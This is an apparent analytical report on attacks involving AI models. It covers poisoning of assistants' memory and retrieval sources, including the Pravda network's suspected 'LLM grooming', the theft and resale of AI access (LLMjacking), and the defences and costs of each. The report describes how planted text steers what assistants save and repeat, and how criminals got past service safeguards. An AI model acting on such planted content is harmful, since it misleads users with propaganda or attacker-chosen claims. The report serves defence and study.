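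Many assistants save only what seems important, which also filters out crude attacks. But *MemPoison* (2026) presents planted text designed to be saved anyway, and it still worked when defenders reworded it or filtered out statistically unusual text. Saving less would help, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that settings such as saving a lot and consulting it often make agents better at long tasks, as well as giving attackers more opportunities.

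### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of retrieval poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. They mostly repost Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspects that the articles are aimed at AI models, a tactic its researchers call "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

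*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard gave ten chatbots three prompts about each of 15 false stories from the Pravda network, which produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and reached no clear conclusion in the rest. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles, according to UNITED24 Media. One of the three prompts was an innocent question and the other two were leading or malicious, so the 33.5 per cent is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see.

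Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support the claim.

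The researchers attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard and five others closely matched obscure Pravda stories. These ten produced all 34 links, at a rate of about one in nine answers. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming should have produced links across all the prompts.

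This is a reasonable test of whether the network has changed what chatbots say about Russia in general. It is much weaker evidence against retrieval poisoning, which affects answers to particular questions and works best where the planted page has little competition. Germain's hot-dog article was a deliberate plant that filled a data void. Lawfare likewise describes disinformation as exploiting data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may create some voids artificially. Their study makes a better case that the problem is uncommon, since a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail.

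But they asked only in English, where reliable sources are plentiful. Nordic fact-checkers asked Copilot in Danish whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flight school. Copilot wrongly answered yes, and its only source was the Danish Pravda site, according to Defence24. A January 2026 study by Policy Genome, reported by Euronews (2026), also found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain propaganda.

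Later tests have not settled the dispute, partly because most of them measured something else:

- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 prompts in five languages to four chatbots, and nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. A chatbot can cite an outlet without endorsing it.
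- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28 per cent of the time. The claims were not specifically from Pravda.
- The think tank Demos tested models from five companies on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake Russian human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6 per cent of answers could have served the propagandists and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a model it has since retired, which was available only to developers.

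These results show that chatbots still repeat some propaganda they find online, but they don't show how much of it results from deliberate targeting. Researchers could compare a chatbot's answers with and without access to the Pravda sites. If the chatbot still repeated the same claims from other websites without that access, blocking the network would achieve little.

The network's pages may also end up in training data. DFRLab found about 40,000 of its English-language pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers filter that archive, so the pages' presence there doesn't show that any model has learned from them.

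### Defences and their cost in answer quality

A chatbot can avoid repeating planted claims by refusing every question, so *PRA-RAG* (2026) aims to minimise the attack's success rate while keeping the share of correct answers above a minimum the operator chooses. NewsGuard's yearly tests roughly illustrate the trade-off. In 2024, when most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, 18 per cent of responses contained false information. By August 2025 the share was 35 per cent, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), though changes in the models and in the news may account for some of the increase.

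The most reliable way to protect a company's own documents is to limit who can edit them. An insurer can require a second employee to approve any change to the policies its assistant reads, which doesn't reduce accuracy but delays updates. A dishonest employee with approval rights could still plant a passage. An operator whose model reads the open web can restrict it to approved sites, but then loses any information that only other sites report. Blocking known bad sites excludes less information, but the operator has to keep finding new ones. The Pravda network, for example, now has more than 180 domains, according to Defence24.

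Source ranking gives more weight to established publishers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of these defences, describes a system called RAGRank that includes a source's authority in the retrieval score. Ranking helps when a search returns both good and bad sources. In a data void, the only source may be a bad one, so the system also needs a minimum standard and should answer that it found nothing reliable when no source meets it. That would have been the right response about the Danish pilot. However, a minimum standard would also suppress true reports from small or new publishers. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may extend that trust to comments left there by strangers.

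An operator can also require agreement between passages. The system splits the passages into separate groups, answers the question from each group and combines the answers, so that a few planted passages can't decide the result. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) traces this method to Xiang and colleagues in 2024. If each group is one passage and the majority wins, the system needs at least N + 1 genuine passages with the right answer to outvote N planted ones, or at least 2N + 1 passages in total. To outvote the five planted texts in *PoisonedRAG*, it would have to read 11 passages instead of five and run the model on each, and the attacker could respond by planting more.

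Requiring agreement also lowers accuracy on questions that need facts from several passages, because those facts may be split across groups. The passages have to be independent, too. The Pravda network reposts the same material across many sites, so five matching passages may all come from one source. Grouping passages by their original publisher would help, if the system can identify the publisher.

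Filters take fewer resources to run. But Zou and colleagues found that neither rewording nor a filter for statistically unusual text was sufficient against planted passages, which were written in fluent English. According to the study of construction regulations, researchers usually test defences against attackers who don't adapt. A low attack success rate in such a test may not last once attackers know which defence they face.

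An operator that logs which passages contributed to each answer can trace a false answer to its source, remove the passage and warn other users whose answers drew on it. Logging doesn't prevent an attack, but it lets the operator undo one without making answers worse. The log needs protection because it may reveal what people asked.

An assistant's memory needs the same kind of record, because deleting a malicious web page doesn't delete the notes the assistant made from it, and the assistant may have merged those notes with harmless ones. If each note is stored with a link to the page or message it came from, the operator can find and delete everything derived from that source. Without these links, users can review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, as Microsoft advises, but they have to suspect a problem first.

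## How LLMjacking runs AI models at a victim's expense

In LLMjacking, an attacker runs an AI model without permission on someone else's account or servers, at the owner's expense. The attacker wants the model's answers as they are, unlike one who plants false text in a model's data or sources to change them.

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 after observing one such attack. The intruders broke into a machine through a flaw, dating from 2021, in an old version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They stole cloud credentials from the machine and used them to target ten AI services.

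### What counts as LLMjacking

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) defines LLMjacking as the illicit use of a language model through compromised credentials. But attackers don't always need credentials. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) studies break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The study also covers attackers who look for models left open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. This report counts both kinds of attack as LLMjacking, but some cases are harder to classify.

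If a company runs an open model on its own server and forgets to set a password, a stranger can find the server and send it requests without stealing any credentials. This is still LLMjacking, because the company pays for the machine and didn't agree to the use. It wouldn't be if the company had opened the model on purpose, for example as a free demonstration. A company that runs its own server pays no charge per token, so the only sign of misuse may be that its own users get slower answers.

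Some visitors to a shop's public support chatbot persuade it to write unrelated computer code for them, and the shop pays for the tokens. Google calls this "low-level resource theft" and distinguishes it from LLMjacking, in which the attacker bypasses the chatbot and uses the model behind it directly. The distinction seems right, because the visitor abuses access he was given and can reach only the model the shop chose. The shop can stop him by limiting the chatbot, but that wouldn't stop an attacker with a stolen key.

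Some intruders run their own models on a victim's computers. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* describes scripts, documented by Google, that search the internet for exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open models, and install the attackers' models on them. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, ran models inside cloud environments it had already broken into. Running its own models let the group avoid sending requests to an AI company that watches for misuse, which may have mattered more than saving money.

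This kind of intruder takes computing power but doesn't use anyone else's model. The crime looks like cryptojacking, in which thieves mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, counts it as LLMjacking, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. It also fits the definition used here, since the attacker runs an AI model on someone else's servers. The victim may have no AI product, though, and a company that watches only its AI bill would miss the intrusion.

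The hardest case to classify is cost harvesting, which is use meant only to raise the victim's bill. Investigators often can't tell from a flood of requests whether anyone wanted the answers, but they can more easily establish how the attacker got in. Under this definition, wasteful requests sent through a stolen account are LLMjacking whatever the attacker's reasons, while a flood of questions to a public chatbot is not.

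Motive is hard to judge, and this also affects published figures. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found cost harvesting to be the most common technique in MITRE's "Impact" category. Yet in July 2026 MITRE still graded the technique as having worked only in research. MITRE's grade may be out of date, and CrowdStrike may also have applied the label to thefts in which the large bill was a side effect.

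### Why the bill grows so fast

Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, calls LLMjacking the new cryptocurrency mining, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Both LLMjacking and cryptojacking turn stolen cloud accounts into money, but Google's researchers say that cryptojacking uses up resources gradually, while LLMjacking can cause large jumps in charges within hours.

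The difference comes from how cloud companies charge. They rent out servers at the same hourly rate however busy the servers are, so a miner can increase the loss only by renting more of them. If a powerful server costs $30 an hour, it adds $720 a day to the bill, and the miner would need about 140 of them to reach $100,000 a day. A model service charges by the token and runs the requests on the provider's own machines, thousands at a time if the account's limits allow it, so a thief can run up the same bill without starting any servers.

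Intruders can use the same server to steal access to AI models or to mine cryptocurrency. On June 12, 2026, the security company Darktrace noticed that a server named LiteLLM-Proxy was repeatedly contacting cryptocurrency-mining sites, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). The server was an AI gateway with permission to use Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and intruders had installed mining software on it. Access to the models would probably have been worth more to them, so the attack may have been automated, without anyone checking what the server was for.

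### From a stolen credential to heavy use

The attacks that Google, CrowdStrike and Sysdig describe follow much the same course, though not every attacker needs every step.

Attackers usually start by obtaining a credential. Some collect API keys that developers have accidentally left in public code on GitHub. More often, according to Help Net Security, the intruders in Google's study had a stolen cloud credential, such as a GitHub access token, a session token (which keeps somebody logged in) or the key to a service account (an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person). A cloud credential can be more dangerous because it may let a thief change the account itself, while an API key may only let him send requests to one service.

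A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got into one cloud account through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake portal for joining a group of LLM users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. The token let the attackers in without a password or a second login check. Sysdig describes another intruder who used working credentials that the victim had left in public online storage.

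The attacker then quietly checks that the credential works. One group in Google's study sent requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. This check can happen within hours of the theft. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. Wiz found that within about four and a half hours, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials for access to AI models, so a company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys may have been too late.

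A working credential may not have permission to run AI models. In a May 2026 case that CrowdStrike investigated, the attacker had a long-term access key for a cloud identity but found the models blocked. Business Standard (2026) reports that the attacker obtained temporary credentials, gained more permissions and met the remaining requirements through the provider's administrative website. According to SiliconANGLE, these included a form about the intended use of the models. An intruder with administrator rights can fill in such a form as the customer, so it is a weak obstacle.

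Intruders also use their new permissions to make sure they can return. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that UNC6993 tried to create more API keys. Other intruders set up extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing cloud bills. If the company revokes only the stolen credential, these new keys and accounts may still work. The victim may lose data as well as money. One intruder searched the victim's data warehouse for administrator passwords and sensitive information, and carried out storage operations that Google's researchers associate with data theft.

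In several of the incidents Mandiant investigated, intruders turned on AI services that had been off in the victim's account. Another intruder in Google's study signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go agreements and selected premium models. The first attackers Sysdig saw, in the spring of 2024, used models already available to the account, but by September others were trying to enable models themselves. A company that uses no AI can therefore receive a large AI bill, and it is less likely than most to be watching for one.

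Heavy use follows, often by many people at once through a relay that sends their requests in the victim's name. One attacker registered a web address resembling that of a computer inside the victim's network and used it to pass the stolen access to a reseller's customers. Providers limit how many requests an account can make in a given time. The intruder who chose premium models got around this by repeatedly creating service accounts and deleting them soon afterwards, which Google calls "burn and rotate". He also kept checking the provider's billing pages to see how much the victim owed. He may have wanted to judge when the owner would notice, or he may have been trying to run up the bill.

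Google's September 2026 report on AI threats includes a case with most of these stages, summarised in @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. A developer accidentally exposed a GitHub access token, and an intruder used it to enter the organisation's Google Cloud account. He switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, and installed LiteLLM and software for Manus, an AI agent, where anyone on the internet could reach them. He created a service account with editing rights and copied its key so he could return. He then searched the organisation's databases for more keys and ran a retrieval system over its data, using computing power the organisation was paying for. Finally, he applied to raise the account's limit on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and started several large servers, also at the organisation's expense.

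### Gateways as stores of many keys

A stolen API key gives access to one provider's models, up to the account's limits, but an intruder who takes over an AI gateway such as LiteLLM can use the company's keys for every provider. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the providers' keys inside the gateway and giving each employee or program a separate gateway key with limited rights. This works only if the gateway can distinguish ordinary users from administrators.

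In one attack that Google's researchers describe, an intruder exploited a flaw in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-40217) to turn ordinary access keys, such as one meant for a single small project, into administrator credentials.

On September 9, 2026, Wiz published an analysis of further weaknesses in LiteLLM. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) lists ways to bypass the login, run code with full control of the machine and, separately, obtain cloud credentials. The credentials may be the most valuable to an attacker because their permissions can extend well beyond AI models, so an intruder could move from the gateway to the company's files and databases.

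Wiz also found that nearly one in ten of the LiteLLM gateways it could see on the public internet still accepted the default key. This key is the same on every installation until the owner changes it, so an attacker can use it to enter those gateways without exploiting a software flaw. Updating the software repairs the flaws but may leave the default key in place. The figure counts gateways that were open to attack, some of which may hold no valuable keys.

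Gateways still have a security advantage. Without one, a company has to give the providers' keys to each of its applications, where more people and programs can read them. A gateway keeps the keys in one place, where the company can set spending limits and replace a stolen key once instead of in a dozen applications. Wiz argues that companies should protect gateways as they would their most critical systems. A gateway protected that way is probably safer than scattered keys, but one that a programmer set up for a trial and forgot is probably less safe.

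### Half a million calls in under eight hours

Google's study describes a thief who supplied a reseller with stolen API keys. The thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second, and the victim faced nearly $1 million in costs. If the bill covers only those calls, each cost about $2.

Two dollars is a lot for one call. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, it buys 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, while a short question and answer totalling 1,000 tokens costs one cent. Much of the use was therefore probably not ordinary chat. Calls of that size would fit AI agents working on large collections of code, because they may send the model long files and a record of their earlier work at every step.

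However, the true average cost per call may have been lower. Infor.pl attributes the bill to the reseller's use of the stolen keys but doesn't say that all of it came from those eight hours. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the study as giving charges of over $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total before victims cut off access. If one victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, the study would probably have given a much higher figure for the worst days. The reseller may have used the account for longer, in which case the $1 million paid for more than 500,000 calls.

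The attacker in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. That is almost 1,700 a second, close to 100 times the minimum rate in Google's case. At $2 each, the requests would have cost nearly $400,000, but that price is unlikely to apply because the provider may have rejected many of them for exceeding the account's limits, and others may have been short. In its summary of the case, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the financial and operational impact as "large-scale" but gives no sum.

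THE Journal lists exhausted quotas and disruption among the possible effects of LLMjacking. If a thief uses up an account's allowance of requests, the owner's products may stop getting answers from the model, even if the provider later cancels the charges.

Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a hijacked account could cost its owner $46,000 a day, and by September it had raised the figure to more than $100,000 as models improved. The charges from actual break-ins in Google's study suggest that the higher estimate was realistic for a severe case.

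### How common LLMjacking is

The most widely repeated figures don't count incidents:

| Figure | Reported in | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100,000 in a day | Infosecurity Magazine, from Google's study | Charges in some of the break-ins that Mandiant investigated |
| Up to $1 million | Infosecurity Magazine, from Google's study | The highest total charges before victims cut off access |
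| More than 500,000 calls | Help Net Security, from Google's study | One thief's use in under eight hours |
| Nearly 200,000 requests | CrowdStrike | Two minutes of one attack |
| 16 per cent | THE Journal, from CrowdStrike's report | The share of observed ATLAS techniques that involved access to AI models |
| Nearly one in ten | Expert Insights, from Wiz's analysis | Public LiteLLM gateways that accepted the default key |
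| Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig | A possible cost, estimated in 2024 |

Mandiant says it responded to "multiple" incidents in 2026 but doesn't say how many. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that they involved several cloud and model providers, and victims in four industries across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. These cases can't show what a typical victim loses, because companies are more likely to call in Mandiant after a serious break-in than over a loss of a few hundred dollars.

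CrowdStrike's 16 per cent is a share of techniques, not of attacks or customers. It could rise because criminals steal more access to models, or because CrowdStrike sees less of the other techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The category also includes access that isn't stolen, such as when an attacker opens an account and pays for it.

The evidence on whether LLMjacking is increasing is mostly the judgement of people who investigate it. Collier says that Google saw only a few incidents at the beginning of 2026 and now sees a whole criminal ecosystem. His colleague Hultquist also reports a significant rise this year. In *LLMjacking*, Sysdig's Morin (2026) describes the change since 2024 as the growth of "an industrialized cybercrime marketplace".

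All these companies sell protection against the crime. Google's study appears on a page that advertises Mandiant's services, CrowdStrike ends its summary by offering a free trial, and Sysdig sells cloud security. Readers have reason to be careful with the companies' forecasts and choice of examples, but not to dismiss the cases, because victims usually call in companies like these and few outsiders see the evidence. The new name can also make the crime seem to grow faster than it does, because investigators might have recorded the same theft as ordinary cloud fraud before 2024.

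LLMjacking is nevertheless probably increasing. Google and Sysdig both report a rise, more companies now have AI accounts worth stealing, and criminals have built services to sell access to them. The size of the increase is unclear.

Cloud and AI companies could give a much better answer, because they know how many customers report stolen keys or dispute their bills, including small developers who would never hire an incident-response firm. A yearly count of confirmed cases, with the median loss, would show the ordinary risk better than another million-dollar example. However, a provider that was the only one to publish such figures might look less safe than its competitors, so regulators or an industry body may have to ask all providers for them at once.

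## The resale of stolen AI access and who bears the loss

An attacker can make money by selling stolen access to an AI model, even without having a use for the model. Access resellers are services that pool and sell access to AI models, and that access is often stolen. According to Business Standard, Google's researchers call these services LLM mixers, and the security group Unit 42 calls them transfer stations.

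The customer gets a key issued by the reseller and never sees the stolen ones. The reseller runs an AI gateway, a type of software that legitimate companies also use. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how, for each request, the gateway picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential and records the tokens used.

A reseller with only one stolen key could no longer sell access once the key's owner revoked it. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a service that held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. If the service divided its requests equally among them, each owner would pay for less than 2 per cent of the traffic, which might be too little to notice. Each account would also stay further below the provider's limit on requests, and losing one key would reduce the service's capacity by less than 2 per cent.

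Some resellers are less careful. The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours was supplying a service called Jet Night. Help Net Security reports that Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably caused by victims revoking their keys. If the service spread its traffic evenly across its pool of accounts, losing one would not take it down, so a few large accounts probably carry much of its load.

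### Lawful resale, shared accounts and shadow APIs

Reselling access is legitimate when the provider has agreed to it. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Subscribers who share an account with friends may break the provider's rules, but they pay for the account themselves.

It is unclear whether some other sellers use stolen access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access through their own credentials, don't reveal where it comes from and get around the providers' regional restrictions. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them. These services break the providers' terms, which prohibit reselling API keys, but their keys are not necessarily stolen, because the sellers could have opened and paid for the accounts themselves. The study tested which models the services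 supplied and did not examine how they had obtained access.

Some evidence suggests that stolen keys enter this market. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. The researchers had posted the key on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share API access, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The test shows that people there will use a key without knowing whose it is, but not how many resellers depend on such keys.

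### Private proxies and Storm-2139

The early resellers relayed requests through free software, which Dark Reading traces to a program published on April 11, 2023. Later versions added passwords, hid the server's real address and stopped recording what users asked. Communities formed around these private proxies on 4chan and Discord, and the proxies' operators quickly added new models. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and attackers had stolen access to it by the next day.

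Microsoft took legal action against one such network, which it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users. Members found customers' credentials in public sources, used them to get into accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's, and altered those services to get past their safeguards. They sold access along with detailed instructions for making prohibited material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

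In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the filings in January, members of the group speculated about who had been identified, and some published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that a rival's proxy had more than 3,500 users, but the sender had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

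Microsoft named four defendants in February 2025, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft considers the members' reaction evidence of a strong deterrent. The lawsuit may have deterred that group, but other sellers were advertising openly within a year.

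### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a more public trade. Their company, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers, which recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. In the operation they reconstruct, a network of bots searches the internet for unprotected AI servers, and other machines test which models each server runs and how good the answers are. A marketplace then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60 per cent. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so buyers need no invitation or technical skill.

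The 35,000 sessions include more than this marketplace's thefts. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, the connectors that link models to other software. The tests usually came two to eight hours after public scanning. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the sellers either watched other people's scan results or did their own scanning, so the roles of scanner and seller may overlap.

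The researchers call this the first LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace that anyone has traced to a named operator. Storm-2139 has a strong claim to have come first, because its providers charged for access and Microsoft had named four of its members almost a year earlier. The more important changes in the newer campaign were its automated search for unprotected servers and its open storefront.

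### Intruders and sellers

By the time Google published its study on November 2, 2026, some criminals had specialised. Clubic reports a case in which one group broke into companies and collected credentials, and another sold the access. The intruders didn't have to find customers, and the sellers could replace lost keys without knowing how to break in. An investigation that shuts down only the sellers leaves the intruders free to supply others.

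A steady supply also lets sellers offer guarantees. According to LB.ua, Google found some who promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account. But not everyone specialises. TechRadar describes an intruder who used access he had stolen to set up public relays himself, and offered several companies' models under an invented brand name.

### What $1 million of stolen use is worth

Jet Night offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One thief supplied Jet Night with eight hours of use worth about $1 million. A competitor that paid for its tokens would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to cover that cost.

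A seller who pays the provider for AI access earns the subscription price minus the provider's charge for the tokens the subscriber uses. A seller with stolen access earns the subscription price minus what he pays the thief for that subscriber's share of the keys. If a subscriber pays $60 a month and uses $1,000 worth of tokens at the provider's prices, the paying seller loses $940, while the seller with stolen access makes a profit as long as that access costs him less than $60.

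The same example shows how wasteful the crime is, because the victim's bill rises by almost $17 for every dollar the reseller takes in. The ratio depends on how the seller charges:

| What the buyer pays | Seller's income from $1 million of stolen use |
|---|---|
| 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price, as in Operation Bizarre Bazaar | $400,000 to $600,000 |
| 97 per cent below the normal price, the largest discount in LB.ua's account | $30,000 |
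| $60 a month, if each subscriber uses $1,000 worth | $60,000 |

Google believes that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. Google's researchers observed a thief supplying Jet Night, which is better evidence against it than its low price. A reseller could also charge low prices without stealing a key by sharing a $200 subscription among five customers at $60 each. He would make $100, though he would probably break the provider's rules.

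Stolen access is cheap, but the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums monitored by Google more than doubled in 2026, as the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply, according to @IT. The price increase suggests that demand grew faster than supply. The kinds of account on sale may also have changed, since buyers now want coding agents such as Devin as well as chatbots.

### Who buys stolen access

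Many buyers just want a lower price. Others live where they can't buy access legally, and Dark Reading reports that ordinary people in Russia, Iran and China use the proxies to get around bans on ChatGPT. Some use them for school essays.

Academic researchers have similar reasons for using shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 services used in 187 research papers, most of them by researchers in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this use as misconduct in itself. They suggest academic discounts and partnerships in which a co-author in a permitted country runs the queries, which would take some customers away from the resellers.

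They wouldn't help with buyers who want to do what providers prohibit. Someone who makes sexual images of celebrities through his own account risks losing it and being identified. Through a reseller, his requests appear to come from the victim. If the provider blocks the account, the victim loses the service and the buyer moves to another key in the pool.

### What the buyer risks

The reseller can read everything that passes through its servers, including any passwords and private documents in the requests. It can also change the model's answers, which is especially dangerous for a developer using a coding agent, because the agent runs commands from those answers with the developer's permissions.

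Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid services, bought from online shops such as Taobao, and 400 free ones. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the model's commands. Seventeen services used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in their requests, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

These numbers are probably minimums. One service behaved normally for 50 requests before it changed anything, and another altered commands only when the agent was running them without asking for approval. A short test could miss both. A reseller that copied the planted credentials but never used them would also have gone unnoticed.

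Buyers also can't be sure who else sees their requests, because one reseller may buy its access from another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays, and strangers began routing other people's traffic through them. The traffic included 440 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without needing the user's approval for each step, so a malicious relay could have taken control of the user's machine.

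A buyer may also get a different model from the one advertised. Zhang and colleagues audited eight models from each of three shadow APIs. They asked each model a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 models, or 46 per cent, failed. Two of the services, for example, claimed to supply GPT-5, but their answers looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs much less to run.

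In four of the 11 failures, the answers matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. The GLM-4-9B result is puzzling because the supposed substitutes scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse, so the fingerprint may have identified the wrong substitute. The researchers say a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it. When they tested the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest ones and missed 5 per cent of substitutions.

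Even the right model can give worse answers through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but it scored 84 per cent on medical exam questions through Google and only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect the sellers limited how long the model could reason, to save money. They found no sign that more expensive offers were more accurate, though 24 offers are too few to rule it out.

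### Who pays the bill

Customers pay the reseller for access, but the provider bills the account's owner, who bears the loss unless the provider waives the charges. A Unit 42 report, described by Business Standard, found cases in which companies lost millions of dollars in charges before anyone discovered and contained the attacks. Such figures are the amounts charged, and they may overstate the companies' final losses if the provider later cancelled part of the bill.

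Dark Reading describes one such case, involving a man who normally paid about $2 a month for a personal Amazon cloud account he used mainly for email. One morning he found that the bill had jumped to $730 in two or three hours. He noticed because he had turned on cost alerts, which Amazon leaves off by default. He closed the account almost immediately, but the charges took time to appear, and the total for about half a day came to $10,000 to $20,000. Amazon's support staff couldn't initially explain what had happened, but the company eventually waived the bill.

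The case shows that a provider may waive charges for stolen access, but a large company can't count on the same treatment. An email user with a $2 bill obviously hadn't meant to buy $10,000 worth of AI. A company that already uses a lot of AI may find it harder to show which requests weren't its own. If its contract makes it responsible for everything done with its credentials, a refund depends on the provider's goodwill. The ban on reselling keys lets a provider close a reseller's own accounts but doesn't settle who pays when the account belongs to a victim.

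Recovering the money from the criminals is difficult. Microsoft's lawsuit disrupted Storm-2139 quickly, but collecting damages from defendants in several countries would be slow at best. In February 2025, Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. A prosecution can punish the people responsible, but it won't repay the victim if the criminals have spent the money or earned far less than the victim lost, for example if a reseller took in $60,000 and the victim lost $1 million.

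Providers have good arguments for charging customers for requests made with stolen keys. The customer decides where to store a key and what it can be used for, and a request with a valid key looks genuine. The provider has also used computing power to answer these requests. If providers refunded every claim, customers would have less reason to protect their keys, and dishonest customers could use the models and then say their keys had been stolen.

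Customers can argue that the provider sets the defaults and sees the usage first. It can compare an account's usage with its past usage and with thousands of other accounts, so a jump from $2 a month to hundreds of dollars in a morning should be easy to spot. Many victims never asked for the AI services that intruders switched on in their accounts. A refund may also cost the provider less than the amount billed, because its prices normally include a profit.

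The Amazon case suggests a reasonable compromise. The customer was better placed to protect the credential, but only Amazon could have shortened the delay before the charges appeared. A customer could pay for stolen use up to when a prompt alert would have reached him, and the provider could pay for the rest. Both would then have a reason to limit the loss. This would be harder to apply to a company whose normal use rises and falls sharply, unless the company had agreed a spending limit with the provider in advance.

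## Detecting and limiting stolen AI use

A company can try to keep its credentials from leaking, make leaked credentials useless, limit how much a thief can spend with them, and detect misuse early. Preventing leaks isn't enough, because thieves also take credentials from suppliers and from employees' own computers.

### Keeping keys from leaking

Developers often write an API key directly into a program for convenience, and anyone who can read the code can then copy the key. GitHub and similar sites run secret scanners, which search code for strings that look like keys.

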